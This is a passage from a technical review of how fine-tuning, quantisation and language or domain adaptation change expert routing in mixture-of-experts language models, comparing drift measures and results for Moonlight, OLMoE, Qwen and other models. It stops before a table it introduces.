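Two busy experts will often process the same token simply because both are busy. To check that the communities reflected more than this, Lee and colleagues generated 100 random graphs for each layer of each checkpoint as a null model. In these graphs, each expert was as busy as before, but the expected weight of an edge depended only on how busy its two experts were.

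The real graphs had higher modularity than the random ones in every case, by an average of 0.132 to 0.210 depending on the training method and subject, so expert usage alone can't explain the communities. But NMI scores were roughly 0.54 to 0.64, and the real graphs' advantage was only 0.037 to 0.091. Much of the apparent agreement with the base model's communities may therefore come from expert usage.

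The score also depends heavily on the share of edges that the graph keeps. The table shows Moonlight's community NMI after one run of ordinary fine-tuning and one run of fine-tuning with a load-balancing loss (LBL).

| Edges kept | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, LBL | Code, ordinary | Code, LBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.734 | 0.689 |
| 10% | 0.580 | 0.547 | 0.590 | 0.541 |
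| 20% | 0.410 | 0.393 | 0.444 | 0.408 |

Raising the threshold from 5% to 20% lowered the score by 0.25 to 0.32 for the four training methods compared, while the methods never differed by more than 0.10 at the same threshold. Scores from studies with different thresholds are therefore not comparable, although ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than fine-tuning with the loss at every threshold. Small gaps are uncertain even within one study, because changing Louvain's random seed moved the score by 0.031 on average, more than the 0.020 gap between the two mathematics results at 5%.

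Normalised mutual information (NMI) is also biased towards groupings with too many groups, as Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) show in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*. If the base model's 64 experts form eight communities of eight, and fine-tuning leaves each expert in a group of its own, the NMI between the two groupings is still 0.67. Keeping fewer edges can isolate more experts, which may partly explain the high scores at 5%.

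Normalized mutual information (NMI) is usually above zero even for random groupings. Two random divisions of 64 experts into eight groups of eight have an average NMI of about 0.23. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the value expected by chance. Lee and colleagues used NMI without this correction, so their scores should be compared with the value expected by chance, not with 0.

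The measure is of little use if the base model has no clear communities to preserve. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts receive much more even traffic than Moonlight's, and four versions of it fine-tuned in different ways all scored about 0.49.

### Differences between runs of the same checkpoint

Even two runs of the same checkpoint may not reach an overlap of 1, because of rounding differences like those Yu and colleagues measured. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one software package, then ran the same text through the model in another. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens had a different selection in at least one of the model's 48 layers.

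The 94% figure would look like enormous drift if the two runs had come from different checkpoints. Top-*k* overlap is less sensitive to this noise. It would still be about 0.99 if each differing selection replaced one of its eight experts. Researchers who count any change in any layer therefore need a repeated run even more than those who report overlap.

The overlap between two runs of the base model gives a ceiling, *C*, for the overlap between two checkpoints. If *O* is the observed overlap between the checkpoints and *F* is the overlap expected by chance, the corrected score is (*O* − *F*)/(*C* − *F*). The repeated runs should vary in the same ways as the two runs used to compare the checkpoints. Ma and colleagues explain that even within one package, a different batch size can change the rounding. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) also lists the number of GPUs and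 the numerical precision as sources of variation between runs.

Numerical precision can have a large effect on measured drift. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that compressing weights to four bits changed 40–57% of expert sets in the chat versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though the routers kept their full precision. The median selection margin was only 0.047 to 0.078. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that compressing Qwen3-30B-A3B changed the top expert in 31.0% of cases. If a researcher compares a 16-bit base model with a four-bit fine-tuned model, much of the measured drift may come from compression.

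The choice of text also adds uncertainty. Tokens in the same prompt are related, and so are one token's selections in different layers, so thousands of records from a few prompts are not thousands of independent observations. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used 510,656 records from OLMoE, which came from only 256 prompts. To account for the dependence between records, they resampled whole prompts 10,000 times to calculate confidence intervals.

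### What caused the drift, and did it matter?

Routing can drift because the router changed or because its input did, and a drift score doesn't distinguish between the two. To separate them, Wang, Gu and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with merged models made from them. They saved the hidden states that reached each router, then passed the merged model's hidden states through the fine-tuned model's router, and the fine-tuned model's hidden states through the merged model's router. Across the six comparisons, in 77.7–96.9% of the cases where routing had drifted, changing only the hidden state changed the selected experts and changing only the router did not. In at most 1.8% of cases, changing the router altered the selection and changing the hidden state did not. The same test works for a base model and its fine-tuned version.

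Drift scores were also poor predictors of harm. Wang, Gu and colleagues restored the original routing at individual tokens in the merged models and checked whether the next-word prediction improved. When a case that improved was paired with one that didn't, the improved case had the larger divergence between router probabilities only 47–52% of the time, about what chance would give.

One likely reason is that different combinations of experts can produce similar outputs. When Wang, Gu and colleagues applied the original and merged routing to the same hidden state, the layer's two outputs pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.896 to 0.976 (1 means identical directions). The experts that had replaced one another were not similar individually, and even the most similar pair in each case averaged below 0.10.

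Comparing only the models' answers would miss this kind of drift. Jin and colleagues point out that if two experts give the same output for a token, switching the token from one to the other leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, but further training on that token will update a different expert.

### Why both checkpoints must read the same text

Top-*k* overlap requires matching tokens, so researchers can't calculate it if each checkpoint writes its own answer. They can still compare utilisation, but the result mixes routing drift with a change in what the model writes. Let *u<sub>B</sub>*(*T*) and *u<sub>F</sub>*(*T*) be the base and fine-tuned models' utilisation on text *T*, and let *T<sub>B</sub>* and *T<sub>F</sub>* be the answers that each wrote. The difference between the models on their own answers is

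$$u_F(T_F) - u_B(T_B) = [u_F(T_F) - u_B(T_F)] + [u_B(T_F) - u_B(T_B)]$$

The first bracket is routing drift on the fine-tuned model's answer. The second is the effect of the different text, measured entirely in the base model. For example, if fine-tuning makes a model answer in code instead of prose, experts that handle code will receive more tokens even if the routing of any given text stays the same.

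Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, recorded how models routed the tokens they generated. They compared two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to follow instructions and the other to write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning version used its experts less evenly on eight of nine test sets. On medical questions, its divergence from uniform use was 1.09, compared with 0.90 for the instruction version. Wang, Lu and colleagues credit the reasoning training with making routing more specialised. But the two versions also wrote different text, so the result doesn't show how differently they would route the same text.

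Even when both versions of the model read the same saved answers, the choice of answers matters, because drift may be larger on the kind of text used in fine-tuning. Measuring drift on a set of answers from each version would show whether it is. Utilisation on each version's own answers is still useful for predicting how busy each expert will be when people use the model.

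## How much does instruction tuning change routing?

Published estimates range from very little change to about half of each token's experts being replaced. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen1.5-MoE with its chat version and found that the two models selected each expert at similar rates, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight on 20,000 examples and found that the tuned model kept, on average, only 47% or 48% of the experts the base model had selected for each token. The two groups used different measures, models, training and test text, so their results don't contradict each other, but it is harder to establish how much each difference contributes to the gap between them.

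### Qwen1.5-MoE and its chat version

Zhang and colleagues put together 1,200 instructions in six categories. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote half of them, and the rest came from public datasets. The base model and its chat version each have 24 layers with 60 routed experts per layer, so the correlation for an instruction compares 1,440 expert frequencies from one model with the corresponding 1,440 from the other.

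They also compared neurons. For each instruction, they kept the neurons active on the largest share of tokens in each version. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Instructions | Correlation of expert frequencies | Jaccard similarity of neuron sets |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.91 | 0.44 |
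| Code | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| General questions | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Text generation | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Summarisation | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The Jaccard similarity understates how stable the neurons were. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of 0.44 share 61% of their members, and two with a similarity of 0.59 share 74%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not significantly change how much the model relies on different experts, and that changes in the neurons inside the experts may explain more of the improvement. But their neuron measure also depends on routing, because a neuron counts as active on a token only if the router selected its expert. Suppose an expert receives 5 of an instruction's 20 tokens in the base model and 3 in the chat version. If a neuron is active on every token its expert receives, its frequency falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and it may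 drop out of the set of frequently active neurons even if the expert's weights are the same.

But neuron sets can change this much without any change in routing. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison for three pairs of dense models, which have no router, and found similarities of 0.38 to 0.62.

### Moonlight after training on one subject

Each example in Lee and colleagues' mathematics and code sets had a prompt and a finished answer, without a reasoning trace. They trained on one set's 20,000 examples for five epochs in batches of 128, or 782 steps, lowering the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.000001. The plain version of this fine-tuning used no load-balancing loss. They measured drift on held-out text from the same collection as the training examples.

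| Comparison with the base model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* overlap | 0.469 | 0.482 |
| Total variation distance | 0.320 | 0.315 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.093 | 0.084 |
| Community NMI | 0.575 | 0.588 |

These are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.002 for overlap.

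Moonlight selects six experts per token. After mathematics training, the average token kept 2.8 of its original experts and had 3.2, or 53%, replaced. Moving 32% of selections would have been enough to produce the observed change in how often each expert was used, so the other 21% were exchanges that cancelled out in the totals.

Some of the remaining overlap may be due to chance. The usual estimate of chance overlap, 0.09, assumes that the model uses all experts equally. But Lee and colleagues report that on answers in a single subject, the base model's selections are about as concentrated as if it used only 25–28% of its experts, or 16 to 18 of them. If two unrelated tokens each selected 6 of 17 equally used experts, their overlap would be about 0.35. Chance overlap between two different checkpoints is probably lower, because fine-tuning changes how often each expert is used. If it were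 0.30, the chance-corrected score for mathematics would be 0.24, compared with 0.41 under the usual estimate. This rough calculation suggests that less of each token's own routing survived than the raw overlap implies.

The amount of routing drift was a poor guide to how much the model had learned. Routing overlap with the base model was nearly the same after mathematics training as after code training. But mathematics training raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks only from about 27% to 29%, while code training raised accuracy on three coding benchmarks from about 12% to 28%.

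Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite in a similar way, with one run per setting. Its community NMI was 0.490 for mathematics and 0.488 for code after plain fine-tuning, and 0.487 and 0.493 with a load-balancing loss. All four scores are lower than Moonlight's after plain fine-tuning, but they don't show that DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routing drifted more.

The base version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite has only weak communities. Lee and colleagues summed the absolute differences between each expert's share of routing and an equal share, and got 0.14 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.54 for Moonlight. Comparing each expert's share on mathematics with its share on code in the same way gave 0.07 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.37 for Moonlight. When routing is this even and varies this little by subject, a small change in the co-activation graph may be enough to change the communities.

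### Did the router change, or its input?

One of Lee and colleagues' other training methods penalises changes to the router's weights:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \, \text{mean}_{\ell} \, \lVert W_\ell - W_\ell^{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

Here *L*<sub>SFT</sub> is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, *W<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the router matrix in layer *ℓ*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. They measured drift with *λ* at 10,000, where an average squared change of 0.0001 adds 1 to the loss, so the penalty strongly discourages changes to the routers.

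Even so, the penalty raised overlap with the base model only from 0.469 to 0.480 for mathematics and from 0.482 to 0.486 for code. The share of replaced experts fell by about 2% in mathematics and by less than 1% in code. If changes in the routers' weights had caused most of the drift, the penalty should have prevented much more of it. This suggests changes in the hidden states reaching the routers account for much of the drift.

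That is an inference, because the experiment did not separate the two causes. The penalty limits changes to the router but doesn't prevent them, and a tiny change can reverse the ranking of two experts whose scores are nearly tied. The penalised overlap figures also come from a single training run.

Moonlight's selection bias is another possible cause of the drift. Lee and colleagues switched off bias updates in the runs that added the base model's preferences to the router's scores, but they don't describe doing so for the runs with the penalty. In the runs without bias updates, overlap was 0.485 for mathematics and 0.481 for code. Bias updates are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drift, although the runs without them also differed from plain fine-tuning in other ways.

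The inference fits the earlier result that, in merged OLMoE models, changes in the hidden states alone were usually enough to change which experts the routers chose. Running the fine-tuned Moonlight's hidden states through the base model's routers would test the inference directly.

### OLMoE and Instella from release to release

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares successive releases of two open models, OLMoE and Instella. For both, these include a base model, versions after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning, and a final version. Comparing only the base and final versions can't show which stage of post-training changed a model. Instella selects 6 of 64 routed experts in each of 26 layers and also has shared experts.

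Zhou and colleagues ran every release of a model on the same tokens. They used plain text without a chat template, so differences in routing between releases reflect their training. The text came from eleven groups covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine, finance, law and Chinese, with 64 documents per group in the main comparison.

They did not measure top-*k* overlap. They calculated an importance score for every neuron in every routed expert:

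$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t a_t)^2}$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the neuron's activation on token *t*, and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert, or zero if the router didn't select that expert. The vector *w* contains the weights that map the neuron's activation to the expert's output. An expert's importance is the sum of its neurons' scores.

Zhou and colleagues ranked the experts and neurons by importance in each release and calculated the rank correlation between one release and the next. The table gives the median over all layers and text groups.

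| Training step | OLMoE experts | OLMoE neurons | Instella experts | Instella neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.915 | 0.853 |
| Supervised to preference tuning | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Preference tuning to final release | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

By this measure, supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the change. In OLMoE, the neuron correlation was 0.028 below 1 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.002 below 1 for the next step. In Instella, the differences were 0.147 and 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning also changed Instella's neuron ranking more than either of the last two steps of its pretraining did, with a mean correlation of 0.849, compared with 0.917 and 0.930 for those steps.

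Developers may train less during preference tuning, as OLMoE's did in their original recipe, so a smaller change in routing at that stage doesn't mean that preference tuning inherently changes routing less.

The small changes after supervised fine-tuning also depended heavily on the text. Zhou and colleagues calculated how each neuron's share of its expert's importance changed on two separate sets of documents. In Instella, the correlation between the changes on the two sets was only 0.15 for preference tuning and 0.18 for the final step, so these two stages had little consistent effect on which neurons mattered within an expert.

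A high correlation in the table doesn't show that tokens still go to the same experts. If an expert loses 100 tokens and gains 100 others that activate its neurons just as strongly, its importance score stays the same. The score can also change without any change in routing, because it includes the neurons' activations and output weights.

Zhou and colleagues also ranked the experts by the number of tokens they received, which is closer to a measure of routing. After Instella's supervised fine-tuning, this ranking had a mean correlation of 0.788 with the base model's, compared with 0.908 for the ranking by importance. Routing therefore changed more than expert importance did. One possible reason is that when a token switches experts, the change often involves the lowest-ranked of its selected experts, which contribute less to the output.

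Zhou and colleagues separated changes in each expert's total share of importance from changes in how its neurons divided that share. In Instella, changes between experts made up about 43% of the combined size of the two components during supervised fine-tuning, compared with 30–38% in the two earlier steps and about 29% in each of the two later ones. Supervised fine-tuning therefore had the largest relative effect on the balance between experts, although most of the change was still within them.

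### Why the estimates differ

The three comparisons differ in almost every respect.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen1.5-MoE | Moonlight | OLMoE and Instella |
| Training | The developers' chat training | One subject, five passes | The developers' post-training stages |
| Test text | Instructions | Text from the training collection | Documents from eleven groups |
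| Main measure | Correlation of expert frequencies | Top-*k* overlap | Rank correlation of importance |

The choice of measure alone can greatly affect how large a routing change appears. For the same two Moonlight checkpoints on the same text, the Jensen–Shannon divergence after mathematics training was 0.093, which looks small against a maximum of 0.69, but the total variation distance was 0.320 and the share of replaced experts was 0.531.

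Expert utilisation can also shift substantially even when the correlation is as high as Zhang and colleagues'. Suppose a layer selects one of five experts for each token. Before fine-tuning, the first expert receives 70% of the tokens and the other four receive 7.5% each. Afterwards, the shares are 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10%. The correlation is 0.95 because the busiest expert is still far ahead of the rest, but the total variation distance is 0.30, close to Moonlight's. Qwen1.5-MoE's routing may therefore have changed substantially despite its correlation of 0.92. Individual tokens could also have changed experts without affecting the frequencies at all.

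But the measure can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues applied the same measure to two models, using the same documents, and found different amounts of change. At the supervised step, the correlation of expert importance was 0.989 in OLMoE and 0.915 in Instella. The difference must come mainly from the models or their training, though the models also tokenize text differently.

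Qwen1.5-MoE's routing may have had less specialisation to lose. In a separate analysis of six models, Zhou and colleagues identified the experts with a disproportionate share of the neurons that mattered for only one kind of text. In the chat version of Qwen1.5-MoE, these experts' share of selections was only 3.7 percentage points higher on their own kind of text than on the others, compared with 13.5 to 26.0 points in the other five models. Zhou and colleagues tested only the chat version, so it is also possible that the base model was more specialised and fine-tuning reduced the difference.

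The amount of training data doesn't readily explain Moonlight's low overlap. Each Moonlight run used 100,000 examples, counting five passes through 20,000, while OLMoE's original supervised stage used about 1.2 million. It may matter more that each Moonlight run covered only one subject. Its updates could keep pushing the hidden states in similar directions, whereas the effects of a varied dataset may partly cancel out. None of the three groups tested this by varying the mix of subjects while holding the amount of training constant.

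The test text probably affects the results too. Lee and colleagues measured drift on the kind of text they had trained on, where training is likely to have the strongest effect. Zhou and colleagues used general documents, and Zhang and colleagues used only instructions.

Routing on prompts can also differ from routing on answers. In Moonlight's base model, the average expert selections for mathematics and code had a cosine similarity of 0.44 on prompts and 0.79 on answers. Drift measured on prompts may therefore be a poor guide to drift on answers.

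The choice of measure is the best-supported explanation for part of the disagreement, because the Moonlight figures show its effect directly. Good evidence also suggests that the model and its training matter, although existing comparisons can't separate the two. Narrow training and the test text could plausibly contribute too, but neither effect has been tested. Measuring top-*k* overlap between the OLMoE releases, on both general documents and the supervised training data, would show whether ordinary instruction tuning replaces anywhere near half of a token's experts.

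### Instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3

Wang, Lu and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B's instruct and reasoning versions with each other but not with the base model, so their figures show how the two post-trained models differ, not how far either has moved from it. The figures also come from each model's own answers, up to 1,024 tokens long.

They measured how unevenly each model used its experts, as the KL divergence from equal use. They also measured domain isolation, which is how much the experts used for one subject differed from those used for the others. They calculated it as one minus the average cosine similarity between a subject's expert use and that of each other subject.

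| Test set | Uneven use, instruct | Uneven use, reasoning | Isolation, instruct | Isolation, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Science | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Medicine, first set | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Medicine, second set | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| General knowledge | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Code, first set | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
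| Code, second set | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Law | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Finance | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The reasoning version used its experts less evenly, concentrating on fewer within a subject, but it also used more of the same experts across subjects. Its domain isolation was lower on seven of the nine sets. Less even use could be a sign of greater specialisation, but isolation should have risen if reasoning training had given each subject a more distinct group of experts.

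The generated text may explain this pattern. A reasoning model tends to write similar phrases as it works through problems on any subject, and those phrases would go to similar experts. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, much of the recorded text may have been reasoning rather than the final answer.

Instella's last training step left the ranking of experts by importance almost unchanged on fixed text. The final release is called Think, which suggests that it is a reasoning model. The Instella result is only weak evidence that the differences in Qwen3 come from the text, because the two models may have had very different reasoning training.

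### Differences between layers

Wang, Lu and colleagues also plotted how unevenly the two Qwen3 versions used their experts in each layer. In the instruct version, the curves for different subjects converged in the later layers. In the reasoning version, unevenness rose sharply in the final layers for some subjects, especially medicine. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning version uses its final layers for specialised reasoning. But those layers come just before the model chooses the next word, so a difference in the words the two versions use could produce a similar rise.

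Zhang and colleagues counted the most frequently active neurons in each layer of Qwen1.5-MoE. Their number rose from the first layers to the middle of the network, then fell, and rose steeply again near the end. The chat version had much the same pattern as the base model. However, these neuron counts could follow the same pattern even if tokens had switched experts within every layer.

The earlier experiment with frozen routers gives more direct evidence. When the attention layers were trained, expert utilisation changed most in the first and last layers of both OLMoE and Mixtral. Moonlight's overlap of 0.469 is an average over 26 layers, so it could hide a similar pattern. For example, an overlap of 0.64 in half the layers and 0.30 in the other half would average 0.47.

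## What do domain and language adaptation do to routing?

Training a model further on a new language usually makes that language and English share more experts. If the training mixes several languages, their routing can also become more distinct in the last layers. A change of domain, for example from web text to code, moves many tokens to different experts, but the router soon returns to using all experts about equally.

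Most of this evidence comes from continued pretraining on hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of tokens, rather than from fine-tuning on small sets of examples like the mathematics and code sets used for Moonlight.

### How far routing moves

In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) trained an ordinary MoE model as a baseline for a new architecture. The baseline selects 3 of 24 experts in each layer and uses about 500 million parameters per token. They adapted separate copies of it to books, mathematics, code and German, using 0.5 billion tokens for each, and compared which experts were selected for text from the new domain before and after adaptation.

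At least one expert changed in 30.7% of selections when every parameter was trainable, and in 21.7% when the routers were frozen. Changes in the hidden states alone therefore produced about 70% as many changed selections as full training, which fits the earlier inference about Moonlight. Training OLMoE on clinical guidelines with frozen routers also changed how often it used each expert.

Part of the drift may be unrelated to the new domain. Training on more of the original pretraining text changed 11% of expert selections, a third to a half of the share changed by training on the new domains.

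Full training replaced between 10% and 31% of the selected experts, a range that reflects the fact that a changed selection can still keep two of its three experts. Fine-tuning replaced about half of the selected experts in Moonlight. The two models differ too much in size and number of experts for this comparison to show that continued pretraining disturbs routing less than fine-tuning does.

### Balance returns quickly, but the model can still forget

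A router can send tokens to new experts and still use every expert about equally. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) tested whether that balance holds when the training data changes. They trained several MoE models on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of German or code. In the main runs, they replayed English text from the first stage, which made up 40% of the German mix and 30% of the code mix.

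Their strongest model selects 3 of 31 routed experts, has one shared expert and uses a load-balancing loss. When the data switched to German, a few experts briefly received far more than their share of tokens. Balance returned within 500 training steps, or about 1 billion tokens, even without replay. Another version used Sinkhorn balancing, which evens out the load before the router picks its experts. Its load barely changed at the switch but settled at a less even distribution.

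On English text, the busiest expert in a typical layer received 4.05% of selections after the full German run and 3.84% after the code run. If the experts were used equally, each would receive 3.2%.

A model can lose earlier abilities even when the load on its experts stays even. After German training without replay, the model's loss on English text rose by 1.055, compared with 0.037 with replay, yet its load on English was still nearly as even as before in every layer but the first. Leaving out replay had a larger effect on which experts received which tokens, lowering agreement with the original selections by 10 to 15 percentage points in all layers.

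Expert selections changed most in the first few layers and somewhat less in the second half of the network. For each token in the vocabulary, Thérien and colleagues also identified the expert that had processed it most often before adaptation, then measured how often the token still went to that expert afterward. On English text, this rate fell in the first five layers and hardly changed in the other 19.

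They suggest that large routing changes in the early layers may be linked to forgetting. The comparison covers only three adapted models, and replay also affects the attention layers and the experts, so the routing changes may be a symptom of forgetting rather than its cause. Having a router didn't make forgetting worse. A dense model with the same computation per token forgot more than the strongest MoE model, by 0.066 against 0.037 for German and 0.059 against 0.046 for code.

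### Hebrew and English experts

Models tend to use their experts least evenly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) found this pattern for Hebrew in two base models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. In the final layers of both, the routers concentrated Hebrew tokens on a small group of experts and spread English tokens more widely.

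They then trained both models on a mix of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. To compare routing, they ran some 1,300 passages, drawn largely from TED talks, through each model in Hebrew and in English. For each expert they calculated a language specificity index:

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{p_i - q_i}{p_i + q_i}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the average probability that the router gives expert *i* on Hebrew tokens, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the average on English tokens. An expert that averages 0.012 on Hebrew and 0.008 on English scores 0.2. Bar Joseph and colleagues call an expert Hebrew-specific if its score is above 0.1, English-specific if it is below −0.1, and shared if it is in between. The cutoff is low, since an expert passes it once one language's average is about 22% higher than the other's.

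They also applied the index to Japanese, using a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that another team had trained further on Japanese text.

| Model and language | Specific to the new language | English-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Hebrew, base | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, Hebrew, continued pretraining | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, Hebrew, base | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, Hebrew, continued pretraining | 0 | 1 | 127 |
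| Nemotron, Hebrew, supervised fine-tuning only | 2 | 3 | 123 |
| Qwen3, Japanese, base | 25 | 36 | 67 |
| Qwen3, Japanese, continued pretraining | 23 | 20 | 85 |

In Qwen3, the number of experts specific to the new language hardly fell. The number of English-specific experts fell from 44 to 19 for Hebrew and from 36 to 20 for Japanese, which matches most of the increase in shared experts. The new language most likely spread to experts that had been used mainly for English. Expert utilisation also became more even for Hebrew than for English in most of Qwen3's layers, though some concentration remained in the last few.

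Supervised fine-tuning removed the crowding in Nemotron's final layers, although continued pretraining spread Hebrew more widely. But a version of Qwen3 with only supervised fine-tuning on Japanese was as crowded in its deepest layers as the base model. Different teams built the two Japanese versions with different data, so the type of training may not explain the difference between them.

### What the Hebrew counts measure

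Each row of the table adds up to 128, but Qwen3 has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 6,144 in total. Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged the index across layers for each expert number, so "expert 17" combines 48 separate networks that have only their number in common. If expert 17 scores 0.6 in one layer and −0.6 in another, the scores cancel out and the expert looks shared between languages. The table therefore can't show how many individual experts favour one language.

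Another of their measures avoids this problem by comparing Hebrew and English expert utilisation within each layer. In Nemotron, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.818 to 0.957 after continued pretraining and to 0.926 after supervised fine-tuning, so utilisation in the two languages did become more alike, whatever the true number of shared experts.

The load-balancing loss may explain some of this. Bar Joseph and colleagues tried three weights for it. With a weight of 0, routing stayed closer to the base model's. A weight of 0.02 made the training loss spike early, so they chose 0.002.

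The loss acts on the total load, so its effect depends on the language mix. Suppose half of all Hebrew tokens reach one Qwen3 expert. If Hebrew is 0.1% of the pretraining text, those tokens are only 0.05% of all tokens and barely affect the loss. If Hebrew is 60% of the text, they are 30% of all tokens, nearly five times an even share, and the loss pushes many of them to other experts. If every expert receives an equal share of both languages, the index is zero for all of them, even if each expert processes Hebrew and English quite differently.

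Average scores on Hebrew benchmarks rose by 0.9 points for Qwen3 and 2.4 for Nemotron after continued pretraining on Hebrew. Bar Joseph and colleagues connect Nemotron's larger gain to its more complete change in routing. But the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, and training on Hebrew should improve Hebrew scores whether or not routing changes.

### Seven languages in OLMoE

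Khandelwal and colleagues expected continued pretraining to separate languages in the routing. They trained OLMoE on English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian, then averaged the router's probabilities over 500 held-out documents per language. They used entropy to measure how widely the router spread each language across the experts, and Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the routing differed between two languages.

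The base model concentrated the other languages on fewer experts than English, and these experts were largely the same across those languages. Continued pretraining spread the languages more widely, though not quite as widely as English. The average routing divergence between languages fell slightly in the first layer, stayed about the same in the middle layers and rose mainly in the last layers.

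Khandelwal and colleagues found that each language used more experts than before, but in the middle layers the differences between languages were about as large as they had been. These divergence results don't fully support their description of routing in the early and middle layers as having become language-agnostic.

The rise in the last layers is compatible with the Hebrew results, although the two seem to conflict. Bar Joseph and colleagues always compared the new language with English, while Khandelwal and colleagues averaged over many pairs of languages, most of which don't include English. Languages that had shared a small group of experts could move closer to English but further from one another, which would raise the average divergence. Khandelwal and colleagues do report that English stood out less after training, although it remained distinct.

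Languages that shared more tokens tended to be routed more alike in the final layer. Khandelwal and colleagues added seven more languages, including Marathi and Dutch, and measured token overlap by running parallel Bible chapters through OLMoE's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The rank correlation between overlap and routing divergence was −0.56. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and had very similar routing. English and Dutch share only about 9%, and their routing differed even though the languages are closely related.

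Language family was a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.11 in absolute value. Geographic distance (0.46) did nearly as well as vocabulary (0.56), and the difference may not be meaningful, since each language appears in many pairs and the pairs therefore aren't independent. A shared script could also explain part of the effect, because a mostly English tokenizer tends to break words in other scripts into small pieces that recur across languages.

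Adapting OLMoE to new languages made it worse at English. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 17.82 to 5.01 on Finnish and rose only from 12.48 to 13.36 on English. But its accuracy on English reading comprehension dropped from 59% to 39%. A small rise in perplexity can therefore accompany a serious loss of ability, even when one-seventh of the documents are in English.

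### Steering a language towards English routing

In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to route other languages more like English. They worked with OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on mathematics, logic and general knowledge in six languages, including Arabic and Spanish.

The researchers first gave the model each training question in English and in the target language, and marked the ones it got right only in English. They then found the longest run of consecutive layers in which the two languages' routing differed least, usually in the middle of the network. In each of these layers, they picked up to eight task experts whose average probability rose most from general English text to correctly solved English examples of the task.

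Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the target language with an added penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \, \text{mean}_{i,\ell} \, D_{KL}\big(r^{\text{en}}_{i,\ell} \,\|\, r^{\text{target}}_{i,\ell}\big)$$

*L*<sub>CE</sub> is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on all examples. The mean covers only the marked questions *i* and the chosen layers *ℓ*. Each *r* contains each task expert's probability, averaged over the answer, plus one combined number for all the remaining experts. Deng and colleagues recorded the English values before fine-tuning and kept them fixed. They set *λ* to 1 in the main experiments.

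Suppose a layer has two task experts, with average probabilities of 0.12 and 0.06 in English and 0.06 each in Arabic. The remaining experts together get 0.82 in English and 0.88 in Arabic. The penalty is 0.12 ln 2 + 0.06 ln 1 + 0.82 ln(0.82/0.88), or about 0.025. About 0.015 of that is because the router gives the task experts too little total probability in Arabic, and the other 0.010 is because it divides that probability between them differently than in English.

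Deng and colleagues trained only LoRA corrections to the experts and froze everything else, including the routers. The penalty could therefore change a layer's routing only by changing the outputs of experts in earlier layers.

The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks and six languages. Routing steering, a method from other researchers, favours the experts the model uses for English at inference time, without any training.

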